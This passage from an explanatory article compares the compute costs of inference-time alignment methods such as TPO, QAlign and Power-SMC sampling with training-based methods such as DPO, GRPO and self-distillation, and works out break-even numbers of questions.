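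Finally, training the reward model also takes compute. This doesn't affect the comparison between TPO and Li and colleagues' DPO model, since both used the same reward model. It matters for QAlign, because ordinary DPO on existing preference pairs needs no reward model. DPO takes about eight operations per weight for each token, six to train the model and two to run a frozen copy for comparison. Training a reward model of the same size on the same pairs takes about six. If the reward model has to be trained, QAlign saves only a quarter of DPO's training compute, and its break-even point falls from 4,700 questions to about 1,200. A user who downloads a ready-made reward model, as Faria and Smith did for their comparison with DPO, avoids this extra training.

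### Training on the outputs of an inference-time method

A developer can also run an inference-time method on a set of training questions, then train the model to produce similar answers directly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) calls this amortising the computation, because the computation used for one training run is spread over all later questions. In the simplest version, the developer samples many answers, keeps those that pass a check and uses them for supervised fine-tuning.

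*BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling while generating only one answer. It can repeat the process, sampling each new round from the newly trained model. If each round succeeded perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 would be equivalent to best-of-64, since the best of four answers that are each the best of four is the best of 16, and the third round multiplies that by four again. The reward model's mistakes would also accumulate over the rounds, so this doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

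The most direct evidence for reasoning comes from Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, who trained models on the outputs of Power-SMC. In each training step:

1. The model being trained writes 16 answers to a question, in blocks of 64 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each new block by its likelihood.
3. As in Power-SMC, the program turns these scores into weights and uses them to drop some answers and copy others.
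4. Training makes each finished answer more likely, in proportion to its weight.

The method uses no answer key or reward model. On 250 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% when the sampler used 16 candidates. After training, the model kept 94% of that gain with one answer. The 94% figure is uncertain because an error of 3 points in either score would change it by about a quarter.

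Training ran for 300 steps with two questions each and used 9,600 answers. Writing an answer, scoring it with the frozen copy and training on it took about five times as much compute as writing it alone, so the whole run took about as much compute as writing 48,000 ordinary answers. Training saves 15 answers on every later question, so it makes up for that compute after about 3,200 questions. That figure is probably an overestimate, since the training questions came from GSM8K, where solutions are short.

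The trained model also scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained with GRPO for the same number of steps, but the standard error of such a difference is about 2.9 points. The run was also short for GRPO, and many of its groups of answers gave no training signal because every answer in the group had the same reward. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues don't propose their method as a replacement for reinforcement learning.

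Talwar and colleagues' base model collapsed when they trained it towards the power distribution. *Sharpen Without Search* adds a second term to the loss that keeps the model close to the original model at a low temperature. The target exponent was 4, but the models' next-token probabilities changed as if it were only 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the strength of this term. This is further evidence that stopping well short of the power distribution helps. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a related method that does the compute-intensive sampling before training begins.

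Training can also incorporate written feedback into the weights. In one method from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model answers a question, receives criticism from an outside judge and revises its answer. Training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the question alone. The size of the update depends on how far the revision's reward exceeds the average reward of the first attempts. GRPO would compare revisions only with one another, which often provides no training signal because they all receive the same reward. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about two thirds of the time.

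The trained model gives better first answers without a judge and beats ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics. By contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the revisions but barely improved the first answers.

How well a model learns from feedback depends on the kind of feedback. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to write, without feedback, what it would write with feedback. Criticism of individual steps in the solution worked best, scoring 16.1 points higher than GRPO and 5.3 points higher than training with a reference solution in the prompt. They found that this criticism changed the model's predictions mainly where the reasoning went wrong, while a reference solution pushed the model to change its predictions at every token because its wording and approach differed from the model's throughout.

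Training can lose some of the gain from inference-time alignment. Li and colleagues' DPO model, which was in effect trained to reproduce the benefit of best-of-5 selection, gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500. Neither they nor Mo and colleagues trained a model on the final answers from TPO or TSAN, so it is unknown how much of those methods' larger gains training would preserve.

### Which conditions favour each side

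Inference-time methods cost less than training when the model has to answer only a few questions, as in a single research project or a trial of a new reward model. They may also be the only option when a company keeps a model's weights private. TPO and TSAN are the easiest to use with such a model because they need only its text output.

Inference-time methods also have an advantage when preferences change, because each change requires a new training run. If a developer replaces the reward model every month, the model has to answer 8,400 questions that month before a new DPO run uses less total compute than TPO, or 19,000 if sampling the training data is included. If a hundred customers had different preferences, each would need to ask that many questions. With TPO, the developer can switch reward models between one question and the next.

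The break-even point also rises if only some questions need TPO. If a test that takes little compute could pick out the hardest 10% of questions, and TPO ran only on those, the break-even point would rise from 8,400 questions to about 84,000.

Heavy, steady use favours training. Over a million questions, TPO would add about 8.7 million PFLOPs, which is 119 times the published compute for training the DPO model, or 53 times if data sampling is included. Training also suits uses where people are waiting for a reply, since a tuned model can answer in one pass. For a developer who has the weights and stable preferences but no answer key, training on a sampler's outputs may require the least compute after a few thousand questions.
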